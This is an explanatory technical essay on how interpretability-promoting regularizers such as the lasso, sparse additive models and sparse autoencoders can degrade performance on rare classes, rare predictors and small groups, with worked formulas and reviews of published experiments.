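# How interpretability-promoting regularizers affect rare but high-stakes cases

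## Simplicity penalties, rare cases and average scores

Interpretability research in machine learning aims at models whose workings people can follow. Some of it builds models that are readable from the start, and some of it describes, after the fact, what goes on inside models that aren't. Both approaches often involve making something smaller, such as a formula with fewer variables or a network with fewer connections. Engineers usually do this by adding a regularizer (a simplicity penalty) to the objective that training minimizes, so that simpler solutions score better.

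When engineers simplify a model until people can read it, the model can do less, and the loss of accuracy need not be even. Accuracy might fall more for rare diseases, small groups and unusual behaviours than for common ones, and an average score might not show this difference.

### The objective, and five families of methods

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the general form of the problem. In lightly simplified notation, training searches for the model $f$ that minimizes

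$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Loss}(f, z_i)\;+\;\lambda\cdot\mathrm{Complexity}(f)$$

The first part is the model's average error over $n$ training examples $z_i$. The second part is a measure of complexity multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ only the fit to the data counts, and raising $\lambda$ favors simpler models even if their error is higher. Rudin and colleagues also allow hard constraints, such as a cap on the number of variables, which are stronger than penalties because a solution must satisfy them. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) turns a set of interpretability requirements into penalties, each with its own $\lambda$, and notes that these encourage the requirements locally but don't guarantee them.

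L0 measures complexity by counting non-zero values, and most people who call a model sparse mean that its L0 is low. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. The usual substitute is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of absolute values and pushes small values to exactly zero.

The oldest of the five families is L1-penalized regression. It predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of input variables (predictors) and penalizes the size of every weight, so that weak predictors drop out of the formula. Sparse additive models replace each weight with a curve and penalize each curve. A patient's risk, for example, might be the sum of a curve for age and a curve for blood pressure. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) adapts this approach to graph-structured data and uses the average absolute height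 of each curve as the penalty.

The other three families concern neural networks. Pruning sets a chosen share of a network's weights to zero. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as beak shape or wing colour, and then decides from those concepts alone. Training often adds a penalty so that each decision depends on only a few concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates another network's activations, the numbers passing through one of its layers, as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary. These units are called latents, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to one feature, meaning a concept or direction that the original network represents internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective as the squared error of the approximation plus $\lambda$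 times the L1 norm of the latents. Some newer versions drop $\lambda$ and instead allow at most $k$ active latents per input.

Unlike users of the other methods, most people who prune a network want it to be smaller and faster and care little about whether it is interpretable. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 300 papers and found that pruning could make networks 10 to 100 times smaller without significant loss of accuracy. It left open whether sparsity makes networks with millions or billions of weights easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) suggests that it can. Researchers wrote a description of what each sampled weight responds to and scored the description on fresh text. Sparse language models did significantly better than comparable dense ones, and roughly a quarter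 of the high-impact weights passed. Pruning puts the same pressure on a network whatever the motive, so its effects on rare cases are relevant here.

### Why rare cases are cheap to lose

If a class makes up 0.1% of the data, errors on that class can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. For example, a model might go from finding all 100 examples of the class in a dataset of 100,000 to finding none. Its recall, the share of true cases it finds, would fall from 100% to zero, but a results table rounded to whole percentages would probably show no change in accuracy.

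The same arithmetic operates inside training. Suppose some parameter helps only on a share $p$ of the examples and lowers the loss on each of them by $\Delta$. Keeping it lowers the average loss by $p\Delta$. A weight penalty, meaning a charge on the model's parameters, costs the same however rarely the parameter matters; call that cost $\lambda c$. The parameter is worth keeping only if

$$p\,\Delta > \lambda c$$

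A parameter useful on one example in a thousand therefore has to help 500 times as much on each of those examples as a parameter useful on half of all examples. An activation penalty instead penalizes the model's internal activity, and only on inputs where a unit is active, so a rarely used unit also incurs little penalty. Sparse autoencoders use an activation penalty, and they miss rare features for somewhat different reasons.

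Average scores favour common cases even without a simplicity penalty. In the 2004 survey *Mining with Rarity*, Weiss uses a set of 937 satellite images, 41 of which contain oil slicks. A classifier that never reported oil would be right on 95.6% of them. Weiss also cites results from 26 datasets in which, on average, the rules classifiers learned for the minority class had two to three times the error rate of the rules for the majority class.

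Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, show how little an average can reveal. They trained two models on census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Both were sums of small decision trees, one with 5 trees and the other with 50, and their accuracies were 85% and 86%. In the data 11% of the women were high earners. The smaller model predicted 6%. On a second dataset, about reoffending, a decision tree with 30 leaves was *more* accurate than one with 1,349, yet it underestimated reoffending in the minority group by more. Anyone choosing between those two trees by accuracy would have picked the one with the larger distortion. (A predicted rate is not recall, though. A model can get the number of high earners right and still name the wrong people.)

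Losing one rare class can leave a model's average accuracy almost unchanged, but losing all the rare classes should lower it noticeably. Many datasets have a few common kinds of example and a great many rare ones, and the rare kinds add up. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calculated the effect on accuracy in a theoretical model where a learner often cannot guess the label of a rare kind without having seen an example of it. With 50,000 kinds, frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A model that fails to fit those examples ends up about 7 percentage points below the best achievable accuracy.

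### Four kinds of rarity, and stakes

Rarity and high stakes are different properties. Weiss's example of a rare pattern is shoppers who buy a food processor and a cooking pan together, and missing them does little harm. Bail decisions are routine, but an error in one can deprive someone of their freedom. The worrying cases are both rare and high-stakes, because accuracy counts every error equally. If missing a case from the 0.1% class does a thousand times the harm of an ordinary mistake, that class accounts for about half of the potential harm but changes accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Engineers can weight errors in the loss by the harm they do, which multiplies $\Delta$ for the rare class and offsets its small $p$, but they have to know beforehand which cases need extra weight.

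"Rare" can describe an input variable, an outcome class or a group. A rare input variable is a predictor that is non-zero in few records, such as the code for an uncommon diagnosis, though the outcome it helps to predict may be common. The oil slicks are a rare outcome class. A rare group is a small set of people or inputs that share an attribute and appear in every class. The usual measure for groups is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the predefined group where it is least accurate.

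Rare cases can also be atypical examples within a common class, like a bird half hidden in foliage among thousands of clear photographs of birds. These are the hardest to track because no label sets them apart, so someone has to find them before scoring them separately. They are also hard to tell from mistakes, and Feldman's argument depends on this difficulty. A single example from an unusual but real kind looks just like a meaningless outlier, so a learner that ignores outliers also ignores some real rare cases. Weiss makes the same point with a diagram in which two wrongly labelled points erase a small region of a class, while four have no effect on a large one.

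The kinds of rare cases overlap. In the census data, women are 33% of the records and high earners are 24%, but high-earning women are 4%.

It also matters whether a case is rare in absolute number or only as a share of the data. One per cent of a thousand records is only ten, too few to learn much from, but one per cent of ten million is a hundred thousand. More data of the same mixture provides more rare examples but leaves their share $p$ unchanged, and at a fixed $\lambda$ the inequality above depends on $p$. In practice, the effects of number and share are harder to separate, because engineers who tune $\lambda$ on held-out data tend to choose weaker penalties as datasets grow.

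### When the penalty is to blame

A poor score on a rare group does not prove that the penalty caused it. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, generated 5,000 artificial college applicants in two equally large groups, one with lower average test scores. They separately added random noise to the inputs, strengthened the regularization, and made admissions and successful members of the disadvantaged group rarer. Each change made the classifiers predict too few admissions for the disadvantaged group. *Proxy Fairness* (2018) lists similar causes, including too few samples from a group, input variables that lack the needed information, and parameters that regularization shrinks more for some groups than for others.

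Training the same kind of model on the same data with and without the penalty can show whether the penalty increases error more on rare cases than on common ones. The reasoning comes from Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), who split a group's error into three parts in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* Noise is the error that remains even for the best possible predictor, given the available inputs. Bias is the error of a model too rigid to fit the group, and variance is the error from learning from one particular, possibly small, sample. Noise does not depend on the model, so it cancels exactly when two models are compared on the same data using squared error. With plain accuracy it may not cancel completely, because their formula then weights noise by how often the model makes the best available prediction, so hard or mislabelled examples can still affect the comparison.

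Ruling out other explanations takes further controls. To test for the effect of scarce data, one can vary the size of the training set and measure how the gap between groups changes. Chen and colleagues fit curves of the form $\alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$ to each group's error, where $n$ is the training set size. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows and reflects the shortage of data, while $\delta$ is the error that more data will not remove. To test for the effect of limited model size, one can compare the penalized model with an unpenalized model that is equally small. (Cunningham and Delany's comparison of 5 trees with 50 varies only size, not the penalty.) If the unpenalized model misses the same examples, they may be hard or mislabeled. These controls all require repeated training runs and enough rare test cases to detect a difference.

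Comparing a sparse autoencoder with a version trained without the penalty makes little sense, because nothing would make the latents sparse without some limit on them. The natural comparison is with the original activations, for example by training a probe (a simple classifier) directly on them.

*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) is a good model for such experiments. The researchers trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the thousand classes of ImageNet, varying one regularizer at a time and averaging 20 runs per setting. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights that shrinks them without setting them to zero, helped some classes and hurt others. For 30% of the classes, a statistical test at 95% confidence rejected the hypothesis that weight decay had raised accuracy. In other architectures, the figure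 ranged from 17% to 79%. Random cropping of the training images, which regularizes a model indirectly, raised average accuracy but cut accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46%. In *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) reported that data augmentation reduced accuracy on individual classes by up to 20%.

This is strong evidence that regularizers hurt some classes more than others, but weaker evidence about the effect of rarity. ImageNet's classes are roughly similar in size, so the minority of classes that did worse were not especially rare. Weight decay and cropping also don't make a network interpretable.

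In some experiments, penalties improved accuracy. *Elastic Representation* (2025) tested penalties on a network's internal representation using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Accuracy on the two smallest groups, both of people with blonde hair, rose steadily with the strength of the penalty and eventually passed the average, probably because the penalty suppressed a shortcut that worked only for the majority. In *CI-CBM* (2026), a concept bottleneck model that learns new classes over time, removing the sparsity penalty made average accuracy slightly worse on two image datasets, but that average doesn't measure the effect on rare concepts.

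A theorem in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) might seem to rule such results out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan simplify a score that ranks applicants by ignoring some attributes and giving everyone who matches on the rest the same average score. For example, if a college stops reading essays, disadvantaged students who write excellent ones lose a way to show their ability. They prove that some more complex score always improves on the simplified one in both the quality of those admitted and the share who come from the disadvantaged group. They prove this by finding a set of applicants with the same score in which some disadvantaged members deserve more than the average, or some advantaged members deserve less, and scoring those members separately.

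I doubt the theorem carries over to trained models as directly as its title suggests. It covers only one definition of simplicity, as its authors point out, and the disadvantaged group in it need not be small. More importantly, it assumes that every applicant's true value is known. In Chen and colleagues' terms, that leaves bias as the only source of error, and a penalty increases bias. In a trained model, a penalty can also reduce variance, which tends to be largest where examples are fewest, so a rare group's error may rise or fall depending on which effect is larger.

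## L1-penalized regression and rare predictors

The lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty. Its predictors are often yes/no variables, such as whether a patient's record contains a certain diagnosis code or whether a review contains a certain word, and most codes and words are rare. A short formula gives the lasso's estimate for such predictors, so one can calculate how rarity affects the estimate before running any experiments.

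### Three ways to scale a yes/no predictor

Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, study a predictor that equals 1 in a share $q$ of $n$ records and 0 in the rest. Its variance is $v = q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 for a balanced predictor ($q$ = 50%) and close to $q$ for a rare one. Before fitting, software usually centres each predictor on its mean and divides it by a scale $s$. The lasso then chooses the coefficients $b_j$ of the rescaled predictors to minimize

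$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2\;+\;\lambda\sum_j |b_j|$$

The first part is a sum over records, so $\lambda$ here is $n$ times as large as it would be with an average.

Suppose that the outcome contains no noise and the predictors are uncorrelated. Each coefficient then has its own solution, in three steps. Multiplying the rescaled predictor by the outcome and adding up over all records gives $\beta^* n v/s$, where $\beta^*$ is the true effect. The penalty moves this number toward zero by $\lambda$, or sets it to exactly zero if its size was below $\lambda$ to begin with (soft-thresholding). Dividing by $nv/s$ converts the result back into the original units:

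$$\hat\beta=\mathrm{sign}(\beta^*)\,\max\!\left(|\beta^*|-\frac{\lambda s}{nv},\;0\right)$$

The lasso therefore shrinks every effect by $\lambda s/(nv)$ and sets any smaller effect to zero. With no scaling ($s=1$), the shrinkage is $\lambda/(nv)$. For a rare predictor, $nv$ is roughly the number of records in which it appears, so the shrinkage is ten times as large for a predictor found in ten records as for one found in a hundred. If the software divides each predictor by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{v}$, the shrinkage is $\lambda/(n\sqrt{v})$, which grows more slowly with rarity. If it divides by the variance, the shrinkage is $\lambda/n$ for every predictor.

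Take 10,000 records and a true effect of 1, and set $\lambda$ in each case so that a balanced predictor keeps 0.98 of its effect. The lasso's estimates are then:

| Records with the predictor | Unscaled ($\lambda$ = 50) | Divided by standard deviation ($\lambda$ = 100) | Divided by variance ($\lambda$ = 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 (1%) | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
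| 10 (0.1%) | 0 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

Without scaling, a predictor that appears in ten records would need a true effect above 5 to survive at all.

Which of these columns applies often depends on the software an analyst happens to use. Larsson and Wallin point out that glmnet, a popular package for fitting the lasso, divides predictors by their standard deviation by default. The documentation of scikit-learn, also popular, recommends leaving yes/no predictors unscaled when the data are mostly zeros. On a public dataset called w1a, the five largest coefficients with standard-deviation scaling were between 1.4 and 1.8. With a method that leaves yes/no predictors unscaled, two of those five were zero and the others were 0.78, 0.63 and 0.08, even though cross-validation had chosen $\lambda$ both times.

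The pattern seems to persist when predictors are correlated and outcomes are noisy, as they are in real data. Larsson and Wallin simulated 500 records with 1,000 yes/no predictors, 20 of which had an effect of 1. Without scaling, the lasso consistently estimated an effect of zero for the most imbalanced of the 20, which took its less common value in only five records. Correlation between predictors did not change this bias in that simulation, and made it somewhat worse in a second one.

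### The price of equal treatment

Dividing by the variance works poorly for rare predictors when the outcome contains noise. Without a penalty, the standard error of a predictor's estimated effect is $\sigma/\sqrt{nv}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If $\sigma$ is 1, the standard error is 0.02 for the balanced predictor in the example and 0.32 for the one present in only ten records. Variance scaling shrinks both estimates by 0.02, which is a full standard error for the balanced predictor but a small fraction of one for the rare predictor. Almost any chance association in those ten records therefore produces a nonzero coefficient.

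Larsson and Wallin give a formula for the probability that a predictor enters the model. For a predictor that has no effect and appears in only ten records, the probability is about 95% with variance scaling, 32% with standard-deviation scaling, and practically zero with no scaling. The 32% is the same as for a balanced predictor with no effect. With variance scaling, a hospital with thousands of rare codes would end up with a model full of them, most of them meaningless, which defeats the penalty's purpose of keeping the model readable.

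They also prove that, as a predictor becomes rarer in a dataset of fixed size, both its estimate and the variance of that estimate go to zero if the predictor is not scaled. Dividing the predictor by its standard deviation or variance instead makes the variance of the estimate grow without bound. This limit is a little artificial, since no predictor can appear in less than one record. They suggest dividing by $v^\delta$ and tuning $\delta$ and $\lambda$ together on held-out data.

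Average prediction error might not settle which $\delta$ to use. On datasets about HIV drug resistance and electricity demand, the lasso could reach a low prediction error over the whole range of $\delta$ tested. The choice clearly mattered only on a third dataset, about the potency of a family of chemicals. If two scalings predict about equally well on average but one ignores rare predictors, average error gives an engineer no reason to prefer the one that doesn't.

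### Rare words in hotel reviews

Rescaling changes how much evidence a rare predictor needs. *Rare Feature Selection in High Dimensions* (Yan and Bien, 2018) instead proposes giving the predictor more evidence by pooling it with similar ones. One example is the word "ghastly", which appears in few hotel reviews, but those reviews are plainly negative. Analysts commonly delete such rare words before fitting a model.

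Their first theorem concerns ordinary least squares, or regression with no penalty. If a yes/no predictor appears in exactly $k$ records, the probability that its estimated effect is wrong by more than $\eta$ is at least $2\Phi(-\eta\sqrt{k}/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With four appearances and $\sigma = 1$, the estimate misses by more than 0.5 at least about 32% of the time. The bound does not depend on the size of the dataset, so adding records without the predictor does not lower it.

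Yan and Bien's second theorem is about the lasso in an extreme case where each predictor is non-zero in just one record. The predictors fall into a few large blocks, and those in the same block share the same true effect, which is zero for one block. For effects within a certain range of sizes, and for any $\lambda$, the probability that the lasso correctly sorts the predictors into positive, negative and zero is at most $1/e$, about 37%, as the dataset grows. With the predictors in each block added up first, there is a $\lambda$ for which the probability approaches 100%.

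In practice nobody knows the blocks, so the method uses a tree of related words. The tree in the experiment was built by clustering adjectives by their use in news articles and Wikipedia, after separating positive words from negative ones. Each node has a parameter, and a word's coefficient is the sum of the parameters on the path from the root to that word. An L1 penalty on the parameters below the root sets many of them to zero. When every parameter below a node is zero, all the words under it share one coefficient, which has the same effect as adding up their counts. A second L1 penalty, on the coefficients themselves, drops words from the model.

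"Rare Feature Selection in High Dimensions" compares the ordinary lasso with a method that uses a tree of related words to share coefficients among them. Both methods predicted one-to-five-star ratings from the 7,787 adjectives in a set of 209,987 TripAdvisor reviews. More than 90% of the adjectives occurred in fewer than 0.5% of the reviews. With 1,700 training reviews, the rarest word the lasso kept was "filthy", which appeared in eight of them (0.47%), while the tree method kept 797 words that each appeared in only one. Of the eight words for noise on one branch of the tree, the lasso used "heard" and "loud" but gave coefficients of zero to "yelled", "shouted", "screaming", "crying", "blaring" and "banging". The tree method gave those six words a small shared negative coefficient.

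The tree method was modestly more accurate than the lasso, with a mean squared error of 0.870 compared with 0.894 on 40,000 held-out reviews. When both methods used all 169,987 training reviews, their errors were nearly equal, at 0.729 and 0.731.

The same experiment tested a third method, the lasso with every adjective found in fewer than 0.5% of reviews deleted beforehand. With 1,700 reviews, its error was 0.895, practically the same as for the lasso with all the words, so at that size the lasso was getting almost nothing from the rare ones. With the full training set, deleting them raised the error from 0.731 to 0.765. The share of reviews containing a rare word had hardly changed, but the number had grown a hundredfold, which made the lasso better able to use the word. In this case, much of the apparent harm from the penalty was due to a shortage of examples.

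Merging works for "shouted" and "yelled" because they mean about the same thing in a hotel review. High-stakes predictors may lack that similarity, since two rare drugs might be neighbors in a tree of drug classes even though only one is dangerous. The method can still give the dangerous drug its own parameter, but only a few records would then support that parameter against an L1 penalty, which was the original difficulty. The tree also has to be roughly right. In simulations, Yan and Bien's method performed steadily worse as they distorted the tree.

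### When dropping a rare predictor is right

Yan and Bien's first theorem is about regression without a penalty, which suggests a good defence of the lasso. If ordinary regression can't estimate a rare effect either, zero may be the better guess. The unpenalized estimate of the coefficient has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/(nv)$, while dropping the predictor gives a squared error of $\beta^{*2}$. Dropping it is therefore better whenever the true effect is smaller in magnitude than the standard error.

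In the example with ten records, an effect of 1 and noise of 1, the expected squared error is 0.1 if the predictor is kept and 1 if it is dropped, so the unscaled lasso should not drop it. If the noise is 5, keeping the predictor gives an error of 2.5 and dropping it still gives 1, so dropping it is right. The penalty wrongly removes a predictor only when the effect is larger than its standard error but below the threshold. For the unscaled lasso in this example with noise of 1, that range is 0.32 to 5.

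Standard-deviation scaling requires equally strong evidence from common and rare predictors, because its threshold always equals the same number of standard errors, $\lambda/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$. In the example that number is exactly 1. For the predictor present in ten records, the unscaled lasso requires 16 standard errors and variance scaling requires 0.06. An engineer who wants a neutral default should probably choose standard-deviation scaling, even though it shrinks rare effects more than common ones.

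This defence relies on expected squared error, which is a poor measure for high-stakes cases. Dropping the predictor in the example raises the average squared error over all 10,000 records by about 0.1%, but on records that contain the predictor, the error rises from about 1.1 to 2. The direction of the error also matters. An unpenalized estimate of a rare drug's harm is too high about as often as it is too low, but shrinkage always pulls it toward "no effect". If overlooking a harmful drug is much worse than investigating a harmless one, the unpenalized estimate can be more useful even though it is noisier.

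### Rare outcomes

The outcome can also be rare, as with bankruptcies among thousands of healthy firms. The usual model is logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of an outcome (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative) as a weighted sum of predictors. An L1 penalty can reduce the model's recall in two ways.

L1-penalized logistic regression has a threshold like the lasso's. When a model has only an intercept, an unscaled yes/no predictor enters it if $nv(r_1-r_0)>\lambda$, where $n$ is the number of records, $v$ is the predictor's variance, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the rates of the outcome with and without the predictor. The condition depends on the difference between the rates, not their ratio. With 10,000 records and $\lambda$ = 50, a predictor present in half the records enters the model if it raises a risk from 40% to 43%, but not if it raises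 a risk fivefold, from 0.4% to 2%. Engineers can compensate with a smaller $\lambda$ if the rare outcome has its own model, but they often use one $\lambda$ for all classes.

The other arises because engineers usually leave the intercept unpenalized, so shrinking the coefficients pulls every prediction toward the overall rate of the outcome. Suppose 7.4% of firms go bankrupt, and a model flags any firm whose predicted chance of bankruptcy is above 50%. If the predictors for one failing firm add 3.0 to its log-odds, the model gives it a 62% chance and flags it. If the penalty shrinks the 3.0 by a fifth and the intercept is unchanged, the prediction falls to 47% and the model misses the firm. In data with equal numbers of failing and healthy firms, the same shrinkage lowers the prediction from 95% to 92%, and the model still flags the firm. Engineers can undo much of this damage by lowering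 the 50% cut-off.

Wang and Ni (2019), in *Predicting Class-Imbalanced Business Risk Using Resampling, Regularization, and Model Emsembling Algorithms*, studied 20,000 American businesses, 7.4% of which went bankrupt. They cite earlier papers in which L1-penalized logistic regression outperformed the unpenalized version on imbalanced data, but in their own tests the two performed about the same on every measure, including recall. Rebalancing the training data raised recall noticeably for both. The penalty's lack of effect isn't surprising, because each training set had about 1,300 bankruptcies and only 36 predictors, which left little variance for a penalty to reduce.

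A test of whether a penalty hurts rare classes more than common ones would ideally compare each class's recall at several values of $\lambda$. Arafat, Tasmin and Poudel (2025) come close to this with 178 Italian wines from three grape varieties, described by 13 chemical measurements. They trained one logistic regression per variety to distinguish it from the other two, both without a penalty and with an L1 penalty of a single strength. The penalty removed between 54% and 69% of the measurements from each model and lowered average accuracy from 98.15% to 93.52%. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points for the most common variety and by 2.8 points for each of the other two.

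The study's results can't show whether the penalty hurts rare classes, common classes or neither. The test set had only 36 bottles, so the three drops amount to one bottle, three bottles and one bottle. The figures also measure each model's accuracy on all 36 bottles, including those of the other two varieties, rather than its recall on one variety. The rarest variety had ten bottles in the test set, so a single bottle would have moved its recall by ten percentage points. That variety is also hardly rare, since it makes up 27% of the data.

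### Rare groups and the balance of the data

A predictor may work differently in a rare group than in the majority, as when the same symptom points to a different illness in a small group of patients. Regression represents such a difference with an interaction term, the product of the group variable and the predictor. When both are centred, independent yes/no variables, the variance of the product is the product of their variances. If 10% of patients belong to the group and 10% have the symptom, the interaction has a variance of 0.0081, about the same as that of a predictor found in 0.8% of records. With 10,000 unscaled records and $\lambda$ = 50, the lasso shrinks the symptom's general effect by 0.06 and its additional effect in the group by 0.62. It therefore tends to apply the majority's formula to the small group.

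Larsson and Wallin found that the common practice of dividing an interaction term by its own standard deviation shrinks it too much unless the binary variable is close to balanced. In their simulation with one binary and one continuous predictor, the estimates were correct when they divided the binary predictor by its variance, the continuous predictor by its standard deviation, and the interaction by the product of those two values.

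*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) provides good evidence that an L1 penalty can also help small groups. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training data, 95% of the birds are on the matching background, and the two mismatched groups contain 184 and 56 of the 4,795 images. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 98.1% of images correctly on average but only 74.9% in its worst group, because it relied partly on the background.

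Kirichenko and colleagues replaced only the network's last layer, which combines the learned features to pick a class. The new layer was an L1-penalized logistic regression, in effect a sparse probe, trained on held-out images with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9% with the L1 penalty and 87.7% without it. On hair colour in CelebA, where blond men are 1% of the data, worst-group accuracy was 46.9% after ordinary training, 86.0% after retraining without the penalty and 88.3% with it.

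Most of the improvement thus came from the balanced data, and a smaller part came from the penalty. One would still expect the penalty to help when examples are few. On Waterbirds, the new layer had 2,048 input features and only about 500 training images, so removing irrelevant features reduced variance a great deal. The researchers also chose the penalty's strength by worst-group accuracy. If they had chosen between the old and new layers by average accuracy, they would have kept the old one, because the new one lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

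An invented example shows why the balance of the data decides whether the penalty helps. It uses the lasso because its solution is simple. A classifier has four yes/no cues for telling waterbirds from landbirds. The background is right for 95% of the training images. Three features of the bird itself, such as its beak, are each right for 90%, independently of one another and of the background. With no penalty, the classifier gives the background the most weight, but the three bird features together can outweigh it. The classifier is right on 98.6% of all images and 73% of those with a mismatched background.

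Adding an L1 penalty, with the squared error averaged over images, shrinks the background's weight by the smallest fraction because the background is the best single cue. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.18, the three bird features together no longer outweigh the background, and the classifier follows the background on every image. Average accuracy falls to 95%, and accuracy on mismatched images falls to zero. If the training images are balanced so that the background is right only half the time, it carries no information and gets no weight. Under the same penalty, the classifier then relies on the three bird features and is 97% accurate in every group. An L1 penalty first removes the features that predict least in the training data, so the composition of that data determines whether it removes the shortcut or the cues the rare group depends on.

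One comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues suggests that a different penalty, weight decay, has a similar effect. When they trained the whole network on the imbalanced Waterbirds data with ten times as much weight decay, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 24.1%, while average accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 94.4%. The size of the worst-group drop is doubtful because they report no repeat runs for the 24.1% result. Worst-group accuracy was also much higher, at 73.8%, with the same increased weight decay but half as much training and a regenerated version of the dataset. In either case, the network had still learned to recognize the birds. Retraining the last layer of the network that scored 24.1% raised its worst-group accuracy to 88.0%.

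Later work supports intervening at the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared ordinary training on Waterbirds with training that minimizes the loss of the worst group. Before last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with the worst-group method. After retraining, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. They also found that strong regularization while training the full network did little to improve its features on most of their datasets.

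Balancing the retraining data by group requires group labels, which don't exist for groups that nobody anticipated. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, in *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, show that group labels are sometimes unnecessary because balancing the classes alone can produce a significant gain. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* (2025), retraining can help the worst group even if the held-out examples come from the training data and their groups are still unequal in size. The paper's experiments did not support one explanation for this, based on how a network's features collapse into tight clusters late in training.

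## Sparse additive models and small groups

Linear regression gives each predictor a single weight, so it can't represent a risk that is high for both the very young and the very old. Additive models, which use curves instead of weights, can. In a generalized additive model (GAM) for a yes/no outcome, the heights of the curves add up to the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}=f_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

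Here $f_0$ is a constant and $f_j$ is the curve for predictor $x_j$. People can read each curve separately because it doesn't depend on the values of the other predictors. A GAM is sparse if most of its curves are flat or nearly flat.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared several ways of fitting these curves. Two of them differ mainly in sparsity. Both start with flat curves and repeatedly add a small decision tree that uses one predictor to correct part of the remaining error. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) adds a tree for each predictor in turn, then repeats the cycle. The sparse variant, EBM-BF (for "best first"), always adds the next tree for whichever predictor reduces the error most. Both stop when held-out performance has not improved for 50 trees.

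Neither method has a simplicity penalty in its objective, but the greedy choice of predictors in EBM-BF probably acts like one. A predictor that matters only to a small group lowers the average error very little, so the algorithm keeps choosing other predictors and may stop training before it selects that one.

### Results for small groups

Chang and colleagues compared the two methods on predicting which criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend (the COMPAS dataset) and which people in US census records earned more than $50,000 a year (the Adult dataset). The table shows each model's cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true outcome. A lower loss is better.

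| Group | People | EBM | EBM-BF (sparse) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS, all** | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.49% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.72% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | −0.02% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | +1.45% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.48% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.26% |
| **Adult, all** | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.27% |
| White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.17% |
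| Black | 3,124 | 0.163 | 0.171 | +5.37% |
| Asian/Pacific | 1,039 | 0.309 | 0.326 | +5.61% |
| Indian/Eskimo | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | +7.13% |
| Other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.05% |

On Adult, the smaller the group, the larger the percentage increase. Someone choosing between the models by AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, would have seen little difference. EBM scored 93.0% on Adult and EBM-BF 92.8%, and on COMPAS the sparse model scored slightly higher.

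The researchers also deleted single predictors from EBM, which is a cleaner test because the fitting method stays the same. Deleting race raised the loss on COMPAS by 0.10% overall, but by 6.08% for Asian defendants and 1.39% for Native Americans. On Adult, it raised the loss by 0.15% overall, 0.02% for white people, 5.61% for the Indian/Eskimo group and 1.04% for "Other". Deleting sex raised the loss on Adult by 5.78% for women and 1.54% for men. On COMPAS, it raised the loss for women by 0.99% but lowered it for Native Americans by 5.32%. Chang and colleagues suggest this may be why the sparse model, which made little use of sex, did better on Native Americans.

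The COMPAS results for the two smallest groups deserve almost no weight. Each of five runs set aside 15% of the records for testing. The group losses have no error bars, and if they come from those test sets, they rest on about 23 predictions in total for Asian defendants and 8 for Native Americans. The whole difference for Asian defendants could arise if the sparse model halved the probability of the true outcome in one of the 23 predictions. For Native Americans, raising a single probability by about a tenth would be enough.

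The Adult groups are large enough to provide about 200 test predictions each, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast between groups. The loss for the Indian/Eskimo group rose by 0.015, almost the same as the overall rise of 0.014. Its percentage rise is higher mainly because its loss was already lower. Similarly, women's loss rose by a larger percentage than men's (7.39% against 4.78%) but by a smaller amount (0.011 against 0.015). The absolute rise seems the fairer measure, because a given rise in loss always means the same proportional fall in the typical probability the model assigns to the correct label.

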